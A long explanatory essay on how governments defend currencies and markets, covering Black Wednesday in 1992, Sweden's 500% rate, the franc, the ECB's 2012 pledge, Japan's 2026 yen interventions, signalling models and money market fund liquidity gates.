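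The Bank of England's dealers reported "no real pressure on sterling" as late as 9 September. By Monday 14 September they noted that traders saw the pound as the next candidate for devaluation. On Tuesday it fell by 1.16%, although the Bank spent $788 million to support it. That day the prime minister's office put the probability of a realignment at zero. Eichengreen and Naef report that officials were preparing to defend the pound on Monday 21 September, the day after the French vote.

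They had less time than that. On Tuesday evening, after the London market closed, journalists circulated remarks that Schlesinger had made to two newspapers, *Handelsblatt* and *The Wall Street Journal*. He had said that a broader realignment would have worked better than devaluing the lira alone, and that he could not rule out further pressure on currencies. When the Bank of England complained, the Bundesbank replied that the story was "unauthorised". The pound fell through its floor in overnight trading.

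### The hours of 16 September

The Bank of England usually bought pounds in secret, but on Wednesday it wanted traders to see it buying. It bought £325 million publicly between 8:00 and 8:30, and another £300 million shortly afterwards. The dealers recorded only "momentary success". By 9:00 the Bank had spent more than £1 billion, about 8% of what it would spend that day.

The Bank then announced a rise in interest rates from 10% to 12%. It normally announced increases at 9:45 but waited until 11:00, which Naef takes as a sign of argument within the government. The selling continued. At 14:15 the Bank announced a second rise, to 15%, to take effect the next day. It then had to buy fewer pounds, but it still could not raise the pound above its floor. The Bundesbank and the Banque de France also bought £100 million and £50 million respectively, using British money but letting traders think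 it was their own.

The Bank of England had by then advised the government to leave the ERM. Ministers first asked the other members to suspend the whole system temporarily, but France wanted to keep it running until its referendum. In the meantime, the Bundesbank insisted on the rule that central banks must keep buying pounds at the floor. At 16:00 the Bank told other central banks that Britain was leaving, and at 19:30 Lamont told the public. The government cancelled the second rate increase before it took effect. By 5 October the pound was 12.5% below its old floor.

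The delay was expensive, because the Bank bought about $20 billion worth of pounds after 9:00, and a 12.5% fall in their value comes to about $2.5 billion. A government that expected to leave would have done better to go before the London market opened, and one determined to stay needed to raise rates before traders began to doubt it. Ministers did neither, and the wait until 11:00 gave traders a reason to think they were still undecided.

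The total loss was much smaller than the $22 billion the Bank sold, because it received pounds in exchange. Historians often give the loss as $4.9 billion and newspapers as £3.3 billion, but Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM* shows that these are the same Treasury estimate in two currencies. The Treasury compared the reserves at later dates with what they would have been if the Bank had not intervened on Black Wednesday or in the run-up to it. The estimate depends on the dates used. HM Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) gives £3.3 billion as of February 1994, while its *The cost of intervention* (2005) gives $4.19 billion for August 1992 to April 1993. In 1994, a minister told Parliament that no "unambiguous estimate" was possible (Hansard, 1994).

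### Measuring the pressure

A measure of only one of a central bank's responses would miss pressure that the bank had absorbed in another way. Eichengreen and Naef therefore built a daily index of exchange market pressure from three quantities: the fall in the currency, the interest rate gap with Germany and the sale of reserves. Each is converted to a common scale by subtracting its average, *μ*, and dividing by its standard deviation, *σ*, a measure of how much it usually varies:

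*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

The index is then the sum

pressure = *z*(fall in the currency) + *z*(interest rate gap with Germany) + *z*(reserves sold)

The index is 6 if the currency's fall is one standard deviation above its average, the interest rate gap is two above and reserve sales are three above. The pound's index rose from 2.5 on 15 September to 49.7 on 16 September, the highest reading for any of the twelve countries between 1986 and 1995. That was about 35 standard deviations above the daily average.

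That number is hard to interpret because the index measures the defence as well as the attack. The largest part of the British reading came from the Bank's purchases, and the next day, with no floor left to defend, the reading was 0.2. Each country's reading also depends on its history. Sweden spent about $57 billion over the crisis, equal to 40% of the liquid liabilities of its financial system, compared with 2% for Britain. But Sweden had intervened heavily on many days, so no single day stood out as much.

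The index also can't show what traders expected. Malz estimated this from the prices of currency options, which investors can use as insurance against a fall. If a devaluation meant a drop of 5%, these prices implied a 4% chance of one within a month on 14 August, 13% on 28 August and 17% on 15 September. Option prices include a premium for bearing risk, so traders may have thought a devaluation less likely than these figures imply. Even so, their expectations were rising for weeks while the Bank's dealers reported calm. Malz suggests that central banks should watch option prices because intervention and confident statements can hold down interest rates for a while without removing the fear of devaluation.

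### What it cost to bet against the pound

A trader who borrowed pounds for a week at 15% a year paid 15/52, or about 0.29%, in interest. If leaving the ERM would make the pound fall by 10%, the bet broke even at a probability *p* where

*p* × 10% = 0.29%

so *p* was only about 3%. At Sweden's rate of 500%, the same week cost 9.6%, and the trader had to be 96% sure of a devaluation. Svensson (1993), in *Fixed Exchange Rates as a Means to Price Stability*, gives the limiting case: if traders are certain of a 10% devaluation within a week, only an interest rate gap of 520% a year will make them indifferent.

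The trader also earns interest on the marks bought with the borrowed pounds. One-month mark deposits paid 9.75% at the end of August, and the last column of the table shows the cost after subtracting this interest.

| Annual interest rate | Cost of borrowing for a week | Break-even chance of a 10% fall | Break-even chance after interest on marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Britain, before the crisis) | 0.19% | 1.9% | Below 0.1% |
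| 12% (Britain, 11:00) | 0.23% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 15% (Britain, 14:15) | 0.29% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| 75% (Sweden, 9 September) | 1.4% | 14% | 13% |
| 500% (Sweden, 16 September) | 9.6% | 96% | 94% |

The British rate increases hurt people with mortgages but added little to a speculator's costs. The calculation leaves out several things, some of which favour the defender. For example, if the peg survives, the currency may rise, and the trader then has to buy it back at a higher price. A 1% rise would increase the break-even probability at 15% interest from about 3% to 12%. A central bank can therefore make the bet much riskier by convincing traders that the currency might recover.

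Traders also have an advantage because their bets can be short. Someone who expects a devaluation overnight needs to borrow for only one night, which costs about 1.4% even at a simple interest rate of 500% a year. *A Simple Test of the Effect of Interest Rate Defense* (Drazen and Hubrich, 2006) calls this an "arithmetic" problem, and points out that an expected overnight fall of just half a percent would justify paying more than 500% a year, compounded daily.

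Traders also draw conclusions from the rate increase itself. They may decide that the government will do anything to keep the peg, or that it is desperate. Drazen and Hubrich tested this with surveys of exchange rate forecasts for eight European countries during the 1992–1993 crisis. Higher overnight rates strengthened most of the currencies in the short term, but they also led forecasters to expect a weaker currency a year or more ahead. Malz adds that traders may take very high rates as a sign of imminent devaluation, especially in a country like Britain, where high rates hurt many people who aren't speculating. Some hedging strategies also involve automatically selling the currency when its interest rate rises.

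### Sweden pays the full price

Sweden had pegged the krona to the ecu, a basket of European currencies, but was not a member of the ERM, so it had no claim on other central banks for support. After Finland gave up a similar peg on 8 September, traders attacked the krona. The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, had raised its marginal rate from 16% to 24%, and then raised it to 75%. A government spokesman told The Independent that "the sky is the limit". On 16 September the rate reached 500%. According to the Library of Congress (2022), this rate applied to commercial banks that borrowed overnight from the Riksbank.

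The krona kept its value that day. According to the Riksbank's *1992*, the government and the opposition agreed on a crisis package three days later, and the Riksbank cut the rate to 50%, then to 24% after a second package and to 11.5% later in the autumn. At 11.5%, a one-week bet on a 10% fall once again broke even if the probability of the fall was about 2%. Traders attacked again in November. The Riksbank lost about $25 billion of reserves in six days and let the krona float on the 19th.

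Sweden could in some ways endure high rates better than Britain, because most Swedish mortgages had fixed rates and households felt the increase more slowly. But its banks were failing. The government had put money into two of them in 1991 and had just guaranteed the debts of a third, Gota Bank. With the 500% rate, the authorities showed that they would accept extreme hardship for a few days, but traders had reason to doubt that they could do so every time the krona came under pressure.

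### France buys its reserves back

When the pound left the ERM, traders moved on to attack the franc. Between 17 and 25 September the Banque de France sold $35 billion of foreign currency, including $10.9 billion on the 22nd. Its reserves had been only about $29 billion in August, so it must have borrowed some of what it sold. French voters narrowly approved the Maastricht Treaty on 20 September, and a few days later money began flowing back into francs. Over the next 23 trading days the Banque de France bought back all $35 billion.

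France even made a profit of about $215 million, because it had bought francs cheaply and sold them after they recovered. Naef calculated this from closing prices, so the exact figure may be wrong, but it shows that speculators who bet against a peg can lose more than the interest. The British defence was not much smaller. France sold about 50% more than Britain did on Black Wednesday, but Treasury figures reported by The Herald put British sales over August and September at almost $40 billion.

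Naef attributes the different outcomes to commitment. The French government wanted a single currency for its own sake, while Britain had joined the ERM to control inflation. Germany also needed France in the system more than it needed Britain. Naef's shorter article, *A small remark with big consequences* (2022), adds that the Bundesbank supported the franc and made no damaging remarks about it. The French also had some luck with timing, because the "yes" vote removed a major source of doubt in the middle of the attack. The case therefore can't show how much German support would have achieved without the vote.

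The defence of the franc was also only partly successful. In July 1993 traders learned that French and German officials could not agree on interest rates, and they began selling francs again. The Bundesbank spent about 47 billion marks supporting the franc over two days. On 2 August ministers widened most ERM bands to 15% on either side. France kept its central rate, but the franc could now fall much further before anyone had to defend it.

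### Reserves or willingness?

Naef argues that currency markets had grown too large for the Bank of England. Their daily turnover was about $880 billion, some forty times what the Bank spent on Black Wednesday. In *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates* (1995), Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff argue instead that the authorities in rich countries have enough resources to defeat almost any private attack, but that the defence becomes very damaging to the economy if traders doubt the authorities will use those resources.

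The French case favours Obstfeld and Rogoff, because the Banque de France faced the same global market and survived. Turnover is also a poor measure of the threat, since it counts purchases and sales made for any reason. But Britain's reserves did matter. Its net position fell from $18 billion to minus $16 billion over August and September, so by the end it was defending the pound with borrowed money. It could perhaps have borrowed more, but further loans would have increased its losses if the peg then failed.

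Traders could not have followed this closely anyway. The official figures showed reserves falling by only about $2 billion, because the government had hidden much of the rest of the fall in forward contracts, which are agreements to exchange currencies at a later date. But traders could see a recession, floating-rate mortgages, a late announcement and a German central banker who seemed to want a realignment.

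In IFR's *The pound, my part in its downfall*, a former trader recalls that interest rate futures fell after the rate increase to 12%, then recovered, and that one desk concluded Soros was buying. These contracts gain value when traders expect lower rates, so the buyer was apparently betting that the government would not keep rates high. This is one person's memory, but it fits Naef's view that traders took the government's hesitation as an invitation to sell.

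### Who or what broke the peg?

The simplest explanation is that Britain had the wrong exchange rate and the wrong interest rate for a country in recession. *The breaking of the pound*, which Huhne, Macintyre and Eisenhammer wrote soon after the event, describes a crisis that had threatened sterling for weeks, if not months. Eichengreen and Naef add a cause from outside Europe, the weak dollar. It lost nearly 20% against the mark between July 1991 and September 1992 as investors moved money from dollars into marks, which pushed the mark up against other European currencies. Svensson doubts that this was decisive, because the dollar was much stronger by the summer of 1993, when the crisis returned.

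Soros is the best-known seller, but his fund was too small to have brought down the pound alone. Time's *Tips from the Master* put his combined profit from the lira and the pound at about $1 billion. Even if all of it came from the pound's 12.5% fall, his position would have been about $8 billion, well under half of what the Bank bought on the day. Other hedge funds and many banks also sold, and the trader in IFR recalls that they often sold before Soros's fund did. His influence on them may have mattered more than his own sales, as the theory of large traders suggests.

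Naef blames Schlesinger's remarks above all. The timing supports this, since the pressure index was moderate when London closed on Tuesday and the pound was below its floor before London opened on Wednesday. Naef found no written record of another event that could explain the change. Schlesinger later said he regretted the remarks but that Soros had already prepared for a fall in the pound. Naef replies that Soros probably came to expect the fall partly from meeting Schlesinger.

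To estimate what would have happened without the remarks, Naef deleted the British pressure readings after 15 September and used a statistical model to predict them for the next twelve days. The model used the interest rate gap with Germany, the dollar-mark exchange rate, and the pressure on France, Italy, Portugal and Spain. It predicted substantial pressure on the pound, but far less than occurred. Naef concludes that nothing but the remarks would have driven Britain out of the ERM at that point.

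The exercise doesn't support a claim this strong. Naef acknowledges that the links between countries may not be causal. The pressure on other currencies after 15 September also partly reflected the remarks and Britain's exit, so the model's inputs don't describe a world without them. More fundamentally, Naef fitted the model to months without a full attack on the pound. Such a model would probably have predicted moderate pressure whatever set off the run, because an attack that begins suddenly at a threshold looks nothing like the days before it. The exercise therefore can't rule out a similar attack a few days later, for instance if the French had voted "no".

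The remarks probably determined when the attack came and made it more violent. They had this effect because ministers had already made the peg depend on a German promise that Schlesinger had never given. Svensson also thinks that critics treated the Bundesbank unfairly. It had suggested raising the value of the mark soon after German reunification, which would have relieved the pressure on everyone else, but France blocked the idea.

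### What Britain changed

Britain never rejoined the ERM. The Bank of England stopped intervening in currency markets, apart from a few joint operations with other countries, and began to use interest rates to target inflation instead of the exchange rate. Traders no longer had a fixed exchange rate to attack, but the government had to persuade them that it would control inflation without one. Svensson noted in 1993 that people still expected substantial long-run inflation after Britain cut interest rates.

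Officials also had to rebuild the reserves without revealing how much they had lost. In November 1992, Lamont's private secretary wrote that officials could hardly justify new public borrowing to replace the reserves, because they had disguised part of the September operations. The private secretary recommended quietly buying foreign currency with pounds, although the Bank feared that this would weaken the pound further. The Treasury did not release the full figures until 2005.

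In *Black Wednesday*, a re-examination published that year, Budd argued that the episode had not been a pure loss. Budd, who had been the Treasury's chief economic adviser, thought Britain could not have adopted its later, more successful monetary arrangements without first having been in the ERM.

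## Deciding what to announce and what to keep secret

Once officials decide to defend a currency or a market, they must choose how much to tell the people betting against it. They can commit publicly to act at a stated price or on stated terms. They can use constructive ambiguity, which is deliberate vagueness about whether, when or on what terms they will act. Or they can act without warning. The Bank of England bought pounds openly in 1992 and gained only brief relief, so acting openly is not enough if traders doubt officials' resolve.

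### What each choice does to a bet

In July 2026 the Bank of Japan's interest rate was 1% and the US Federal Reserve's was between 3.5% and 3.75%. At those rates, a trader who borrowed $10 million worth of yen and held dollars instead earned about $22,000 a month from the difference. If the authorities pushed the dollar down from 164 yen to 155, the trader lost about $580,000, or more than two years of that income. If the exchange rate otherwise stayed the same, the trade lost money on average once the chance of such a move in any month rose above about 4%.

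A surprise operation raises the trader's expected loss, because a trader who is warned can buy the yen back beforehand, lose almost nothing, and sell again at a higher price afterwards. But surprise is hard to repeat, because traders who have suffered one operation watch for the next. A surprise operation also leaves the interest rate gap unchanged.

A public commitment works if it persuades traders that their chance of winning the bet is below break-even. Of these choices, only a public commitment also reassures people who aren't speculating, such as a firm wondering whether to buy dollars early. But if traders don't believe the promise, they still learn from it the price at which the central bank will keep buying the currency from them, which gives them a one-way bet.

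Ambiguity leaves traders guessing when officials will act. Officials can do nothing on a bad day without breaking their word, and traders have no published number to coordinate around. The policy fails if officials keep hinting and never act, or if traders work out the pattern behind the hints. It also does little to reassure a bank's depositors, who may withdraw their money because nobody will say whether it is safe.

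### How a defence can reveal worry

When a central bank raises interest rates or borrows reserves to defend a peg, traders may infer that it is anxious to escape an attack that would otherwise succeed. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006) argue in *Signaling in a Global Game* that Morris and Shin's model of a single run threshold, which seems to imply that officials can always make a peg safer by making attacks more expensive, ignores this inference.

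In their model, *θ* is the defender's strength, meaning both how much it values the peg and how large an attack it will withstand. Each trader has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of *θ*. Attacking costs *r* and pays 1 if the peg falls, which happens if the share of traders who attack, *A*, is greater than *θ*. Before the traders choose, the defender can raise *r* at a cost of *C*(*r*). If the peg survives, the defender ends up with

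*θ* − *A* − *C*(*r*)

and if it falls, the defender has simply lost *C*(*r*).

If *r* were fixed in advance, the peg would fall whenever *θ* was below 1 − *r*. The threshold would be 0.8 with an *r* of 0.2 and 0.6 with an *r* of 0.4, so a defender with a strength of 0.7 could seemingly save the peg by raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.4.

However, only some defenders would choose the increase. A very weak one would decide that keeping the peg didn't justify it, and a very strong one would face too small an attack to need it. Traders who see an increase can therefore infer that the defender's strength is somewhere in between, where the outcome depends on what they all do next. They can settle on more than one interpretation of the increase.

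Suppose any increase in *r* costs the defender twice its size, so that going from 0.2 to 0.4 costs 0.4. If traders ignore increases, the defender has no reason to make one, and the peg falls at any strength below 0.8. If they all back off when *r* reaches 0.4, the peg falls only at strengths below 0.4. If they back off only at 0.5, the threshold is 0.6 and an increase to 0.4 is wasted. A defender with a strength of 0.5 therefore keeps the peg if traders back off at 0.4 and loses it in the other two cases, even though only the traders' response differs. Traders may even take any increase as proof that a large enough attack would succeed, and attack more readily.

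The result still holds if traders see the measure only imperfectly. It also holds if the measure costs the defender money without making attacks more expensive, because the signal is what matters. It does not hold if the defender sets *r* before learning its own strength, because traders then learn nothing from the choice. This is a reason to adopt measures in calm times, perhaps with published numerical triggers.

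An official cannot use the model to predict which reading traders will adopt. But Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, in *Robust predictions in global games with multiple equilibria*, identify results that hold under every reading. Only defenders of intermediate strength intervene, and only weak ones devalue. The option to intervene can harm only strong defenders, presumably because traders may take their inaction for weakness. The practical lesson for an official during an attack is that a half-measure can be the worst choice, since it costs something and may convince nobody.

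### The pledge that the ECB never had to carry out

In the summer of 2012, investors were selling Spanish and Italian government bonds, partly because they feared the two countries would leave the euro. When a bond's price falls, its yield (the annual return to a new buyer) rises, and so does the government's cost of new borrowing. The fear was therefore making the debts harder to repay. Spain's ten-year yield passed 7.5% in late July.

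On 26 July Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said in London that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, within its mandate. Investors were disappointed on 2 August, when he outlined a bond-buying programme but announced no immediate purchases, and Spain's ten-year yield rose back above 7%. The ECB published the terms of the programme, Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), on 6 September. It has never bought a bond under OMT, but by the end of the year Spain's yield was down to about 5.3%, and Italy's had fallen from about 6.5% to 4.5%.

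Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of the OMT Announcements*, estimated how much of the fall came from the ECB's statements by looking at yields around the three dates and allowing for other economic news. They found that the announcements lowered two-year yields in Italy and Spain by about two percentage points and left those in Germany and France roughly unchanged. De Grauwe and Ji (2013), in *Panic-Driven Austerity in the Eurozone and its Implications*, found that the gap with German yields narrowed most in the countries where it had been widest, even though debts kept growing relative to national income. That is what one would expect if fear had caused much of the pressure.

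Investors had several reasons to believe the pledge:

- The ECB creates euros, so it could not run out of the money it was promising to spend. It set no limit on purchases in advance. The Bank of England in 1992 had needed foreign currency and German help.
- A country had to accept a programme with the euro area's rescue fund before the ECB would buy its bonds. This made the promise less generous but easier for Germany to accept, and Angela Merkel's government supported it over the objections of the Bundesbank's president.
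- The ECB said that it would rank equally with private investors in a default. It had escaped losses when Greece restructured its debt earlier that year, so investors had come to fear that its purchases would leave them with more of any loss.

The pledge was also well timed, because European leaders had agreed in June to create a common bank supervisor and the permanent rescue fund began work in October. German plaintiffs challenged OMT in court, and the case lasted until 2016. Nobody knows how investors would have reacted if a large country had asked for help and its parliament had rejected the conditions.

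An unlimited supply of money is not always enough to sustain a promise either. In September 2011 the Swiss National Bank promised to buy unlimited amounts of foreign currency to stop the franc from rising beyond 1.20 per euro. It could create all the francs it needed, but its holdings of foreign currency grew so large that it no longer wanted to keep the promise. It dropped the limit without warning on 15 January 2015, and the franc rose by more than 10% that day. The bank could hardly have announced its exit in advance, since traders would have bought francs first.

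### Japan stops warning traders

Japan has no peg, but in 2026 its government tried to stop the yen from falling. It bought a record 11.7 trillion yen between late April and early May, after officials had warned traders in increasingly strong terms. According to The Straits Times' *Japan shifting to ambush intervention tactics against yen speculators, sources say* (2026), these warnings gave traders a chance to close their bets without a loss. The yen recovered briefly and then fell to a 40-year low at the end of June.

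Atsushi Mimura, the finance ministry's top currency official, then stopped commenting on the yen, and officials avoided suggesting any exchange rate at which they would act. Sources told the newspaper that the aim was to "hit speculators hard". The ministry next bought yen on 30 July. Jiji Press's *Japan Bought Record 7.9 T. Yen in Forex Intervention July 30* (2026) gives the official amounts for that day and the two operations that followed.

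| Date in 2026 | What happened | Yen per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | The yen reached a 40-year low | 162.66 |
| 23 July | It fell further | 163.99 |
| 30 July | Japan bought 7.98 trillion yen | From about 164 to below 158, then back to 160 |
| 31 July | Japan bought 5.55 trillion yen, and the US also bought | About 157.6 |
| 3 August | Japan bought 1.87 trillion yen and confirmed the joint action | About 155 |
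| 28 August | No new operation | About 159 |
| 8 September | No new operation | About 152 |
| 18 September | The Bank of Japan raised its rate to 1.25% | About 155 |
| 9 November | Japan published its daily figures | About 158 |
| 1 December | The yen reached a four-month low | 160.90 |

The three operations came to 15.4 trillion yen. Xinhua's *Japan, U.S. intervened in currency market for 1st time in 15 years* (2026) reports that in the first, the yen strengthened by almost five to the dollar in about 50 minutes, then lost about half of that gain. According to EconoTimes' *New York Fed Bought ¥79.4 Billion in Yen for Treasury in July* (2026), the New York Fed, which carries out currency operations for the US Treasury, later said that traders had amplified the yen's rise by closing their bets against it. This is the best evidence that the change of tactics worked as the ministry had intended.

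The secrecy was incomplete, though. Anyone who read the news on 2 July knew that the ministry was planning a surprise intervention. On 22 July the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, promised "appropriate and decisive action at any time if necessary", as reported in News On Japan's *Finance Minister Hints at Yen Intervention*. Traders were uncertain mainly about the intervention's date and size.

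### Why the yen rose, and why it fell again

Much else changed between May and August, so Japan's experience is not a clean test of surprise. The summer operations were about 30% larger than those of the spring. Adler, Lisack and Mano (2015), in *Unveiling the Effects of Foreign Exchange Intervention*, used data from many countries to estimate that buying foreign currency worth 1% of national output weakens the home currency by 1.7% to 2%. If the same holds in reverse, Japan's purchases of yen, at roughly 2.4% of its output, would have strengthened the yen by 4% to 5%. The dollar actually fell by about 5.5%, from 164 yen to 155. The estimate is only a rough guide, because it averages over countries whose currency markets are mostly much smaller than Japan's, but it suggests that surprise accounted for little of the dollar's fall.

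Japan also had American support, which mattered more as a signal than as money. On 30 July news spread that the New York Fed had made "rate checks", asking banks for their prices without trading. Traders took these as a sign that it might soon buy yen. In January a rate check, with no reported purchase, may have pushed the dollar down from about 157.50 yen to 155.66 in an afternoon, according to *NY Fed carried out dollar/yen rate checks, source says* (Chavez-Dreyfuss, 2026).

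On 31 July the US Treasury told several banks to be ready for action (AAP, *US intervenes to support yen after Japan steps in*, 2026). A photographer captured a note in front of the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about buying $5–10 billion worth of yen. The Treasury bought only $497 million worth, as Dey's *US Treasury bought yen in July* (2026) reported in November, when the New York Fed published its accounts. That was less than 2% of what Japan spent on the same day. So for three months traders knew that the US was involved but not how little it had spent.

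Publicity may also have helped. The Jerusalem Post's *Japan, US confirm joint yen-buying intervention, signal more action* reports that the yen rose by more than 1% on 3 August after the two governments confirmed that they had bought yen and threatened to do it again. But Japan also bought yen that day, so nobody can separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of the purchases.

News reports disagree about how rare the joint action was because they count different things. It was the first joint operation of any kind in 15 years, but in the previous one, in March 2011, the US and its partners were trying to weaken the yen, which had risen after the earthquake in eastern Japan. Manur (2026) makes this distinction in *Washington Assumes the Burden of a Sliding Yen*, while AAP mistakenly describes the 2011 operation as support for the yen. The last joint operation to strengthen the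 yen was 28 years before this one, on 17 June 1998, when the US bought $833 million worth, according to Universal Asset Owners' *Japan just showed you how a reserve event gets managed*.

Interest rates complicate the story further. In late July the Bank of Japan left its rate unchanged but hinted at an increase in September. At the start of September Bessent said he was confident that the bank would act, and claimed to have "information that the market doesn't have" (Central Banking, *Bessent believes BoJ will act in support of yen*, 2026). The yen reached 152 a week later. The rate increase on 18 September disappointed traders, who noticed that two of the bank's board members had voted against it, and the yen fell sharply (News On Japan, *BOJ Raises Policy Rate to 1.25% as Yen Weakens*). The Federal Reserve had raised its rate two days earlier (Kageyama, *Japan's central bank raises benchmark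 interest rate to 1.25%*, 2026).

Japan may still have gained something from its new reputation. On 4 September the economist Robin Brooks was certain that the ministry had just bought yen again, and he wrote in *Did Japan Just Intervene Again?* (Brooks, 2026) that he could not believe anyone doubted it. But the official figures list no operation after 3 August. If traders made the same mistake, their fear of another surprise intervention supported the yen for a while without the ministry spending anything.

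The intervention didn't support the yen for long. Xinhua's *Japan's record single-day yen intervention revealed in official Q3 data* (2026) attributes the yen's return to 158 per dollar to the persistent gap between Japanese and American interest rates. By then officials had gone back to issuing warnings. In late September Mimura asked markets to take a "very clear" message at face value (AsiaOne's *Japan's currency diplomat Mimura urges markets to heed 'very clear' warning*, 2026). In mid-November, with the dollar approaching 160 yen, he said it was "too early to forget" the summer's operations. On 2 December, after the yen had fallen past 160, Katayama again threatened decisive action (Xinhua's *Japan finance chief warns of decisive action as yen falls*, 2026). Officials have never named 160 as a limit, but traders can see the exchange rates at which they issue warnings.

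### What other countries' interventions show

The largest study of whether intervention works is *When Is Foreign Exchange Intervention Effective?* by Fratzscher, Gloede, Menkhoff and colleagues (2019). They collected daily data, much of it confidential, on operations in 33 countries from 1995 to 2011. By some criteria, intervention succeeded more than 80% of the time. It was good at smoothing a currency's movements and at keeping it within a narrow band where the government had promised one. Moving a floating currency to a different level was harder. That took large sums and worked better when the authorities made the operation public and supported it with statements.

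The 80% figure may overstate how well intervention works, because a currency that is as likely to rise as to fall will move in the desired direction half the time by luck, and central banks can choose to intervene when they think it is about to turn anyway. The effect of size is also hard to separate from the effect of determination, since a government that spends a lot usually cares more about the result.

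The study need not contradict Japan's decision to go quiet, because a central bank can keep an operation secret until it begins and then announce it while it is under way or just afterwards. Traders then cannot close their positions beforehand, but they still learn that the authorities are willing to spend. Japan came close to this on 3 August, although it waited until November to give the daily amounts.

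Evidence from Japan's past interventions favours both surprise and partners. In *Is Foreign Exchange Intervention Effective?*, Ito (2002) examined Japan's operations from 1991 to 2001 and found that they had a measurable effect in the second half of the decade, when they were also less predictable. Joint operations with the US were 20 to 50 times as effective as those Japan carried out alone. Some of that difference may arise because the US joined when intervention was already more likely to succeed, for instance when a currency was so far out of line that it was likely to reverse anyway. Even so, the finding suggests that the small American purchase in 2026 mattered more than its size would imply.

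### When to promise and when to stay quiet

Officials should commit publicly if three conditions hold: fear is driving the pressure, they can afford to keep the promise whenever traders might test it, and the governments or courts that could block them are unlikely to. They should then publish the terms too, because investors will look for any that are missing, as they did on 2 August 2012. If the means or the political support are in doubt, officials should name no price, keep the timing secret, act on a large scale and disclose the operation soon afterwards. In both cases, they should avoid threats they don't intend to carry out.

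Neither a public commitment nor a surprise measure will save a policy that cannot last. Surprise also works poorly when most of the sellers are firms covering real debts, because they need to know they will be able to get foreign currency later.

Joint action makes secrecy harder because more people have to know. The US Treasury had alerted banks hours before it bought yen, and the press had reported the rate checks the day before. Officials who need a partner should therefore expect to surprise traders only with the first operation, and should agree in advance on what both governments will say when the news gets out. A partner who says something different can do a lot of damage, as Schlesinger's remarks did in 1992.

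## Setting triggers that people can see coming

A trigger is a stated level or event at which a measure starts, such as a price fall that halts trading. Setting one in calm times avoids signalling weakness, as a hurried defence can. But everyone can see how close the trigger is, so people start to act before the market reaches it.

### Who gains by moving first?

Whether a trigger calms people or hurries them depends on what happens to those who wait. A gate, which stops investors from withdrawing their money, hurts only the people still invested when it closes, so it rewards leaving early. A standing offer to buy at a floor price reduces that reward. Suppose a bond trades at 100 and its holders fear a fall to 80. Waiting could cost them 20, but only 5 if a central bank will buy any amount at 95.

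An offer to buy at a floor price has to be big enough for everyone who wants to sell. A currency peg is such an offer, but when reserves are limited, only the first sellers get that price. The same question of size applies to any exchange rate that officials say they will defend, and to automatic lending facilities for crises driven by AI traders.

The model of the run threshold gives a sense of how much this matters. In that model, staying costs *c* and pays *b* if no crisis comes, and the threshold is *c*/*b*. Now suppose that a crisis sets off a measure that takes a further *g* from everyone who stayed. The person at the cut-off is indifferent when

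*θ***b* − *c* − (1 − *θ**)*g* = 0

which gives

*θ** = (*c* + *g*)/(*b* + *g*)

With *c* = 1 and *b* = 4, a gate that imposes a loss of 1 on those still inside raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.4, so institutions that would have survived now fail. A backstop that pays 0.5 to those who stayed sets *g* to −0.5 and lowers the threshold to about 0.14. A fee on leaving can slow a run or speed it up, depending on whether people can leave before it takes effect.

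### The 30% line in money market funds

US money market funds take cash from companies and savers, promise to return it on demand, and lend it out for short periods. Prime funds lend mostly to banks and companies, by buying short-term debt that is hard to sell in a crisis. After a run on these funds in 2008, the SEC adopted new rules in 2014, which took effect in October 2016. The rules let a prime fund suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days, charge a fee of up to 2% on them, or both, once its weekly liquid assets (cash, Treasuries and anything else that turns into cash within a week) fell below 30% of the total.

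SEC Chair Mary Jo White expected this to reduce the risk of runs. Two of the five commissioners voted against the rules, and Commissioner Kara Stein warned that investors would rush to redeem as a gate became more likely.

Some arithmetic supports Stein. A fund pays departing investors out of its liquid assets, so each withdrawal moves the fund closer to the line. A fund that starts with 35% in weekly liquid assets crosses the line when just over 7% of its money leaves, while a fund that starts with 45% can lose about 21%. A 2% fee would cost an investor with $10 million in the fund $200,000. Leaving a day early costs at most a day's interest, which is about $400 at 1.5% a year. The investor is therefore better off leaving if the chance of a fee the next day is more than about 0.2%.

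The test came in March 2020, when investors withdrew $96 billion from institutional prime funds in two weeks, about 30% of the funds' total assets. *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses daily data on these funds from 6 February to 20 March. It estimates how strongly each fund's flows depended on its weekly liquid assets two days earlier, the latest figure investors could see, and whether this changed when the run began on 9 March. The estimates control for differences in the funds' yields, expenses, holdings, size, age and links to banks.

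Before the run, investors paid no measurable attention to the figure. During it, a fund whose weekly liquid assets were one standard deviation (6.5 percentage points) lower lost an extra 0.9% of its assets each day, about a third of the average daily outflow. The effect was stronger near the threshold. For funds below 40%, the same difference was associated with an extra outflow of about 2% a day, a third more than for funds above 50%.

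Li and colleagues found that a fund's daily liquid assets, the share it could turn into cash overnight, had no significant effect on withdrawals. Funds had to publish this number too, but no gate or fee depended on it. Investors who were simply avoiding funds short of cash should have watched it closely, so the finding suggests that the rules themselves mattered. To check that low liquidity was causing withdrawals and not the other way round, they used only the changes in liquidity that came from assets maturing on dates fixed before the crisis, and the result held.

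The 2008 run provides another comparison, because no gates existed then. A difference of 6.5 points in liquid assets was associated with an extra outflow of only about 0.13% a day, and the effect did not grow as funds approached 30%. The comparison is slightly imperfect because nobody published weekly liquid assets in 2008. The researchers had to reconstruct a weekly approximation, and investors could not have followed the figure as they did in 2020.

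The evidence is strong that the 30% line concentrated the 2020 run on the funds closest to it. The evidence that the run would have been much smaller without the line is weaker, because institutional prime funds also lost about 30% of their assets in two weeks in 2008, before the line existed. Any harm the line did occurred without any fund imposing a gate or a fee. Only one fund fell below 30%, and it imposed neither. Its investors kept leaving, and it decided to close in July.

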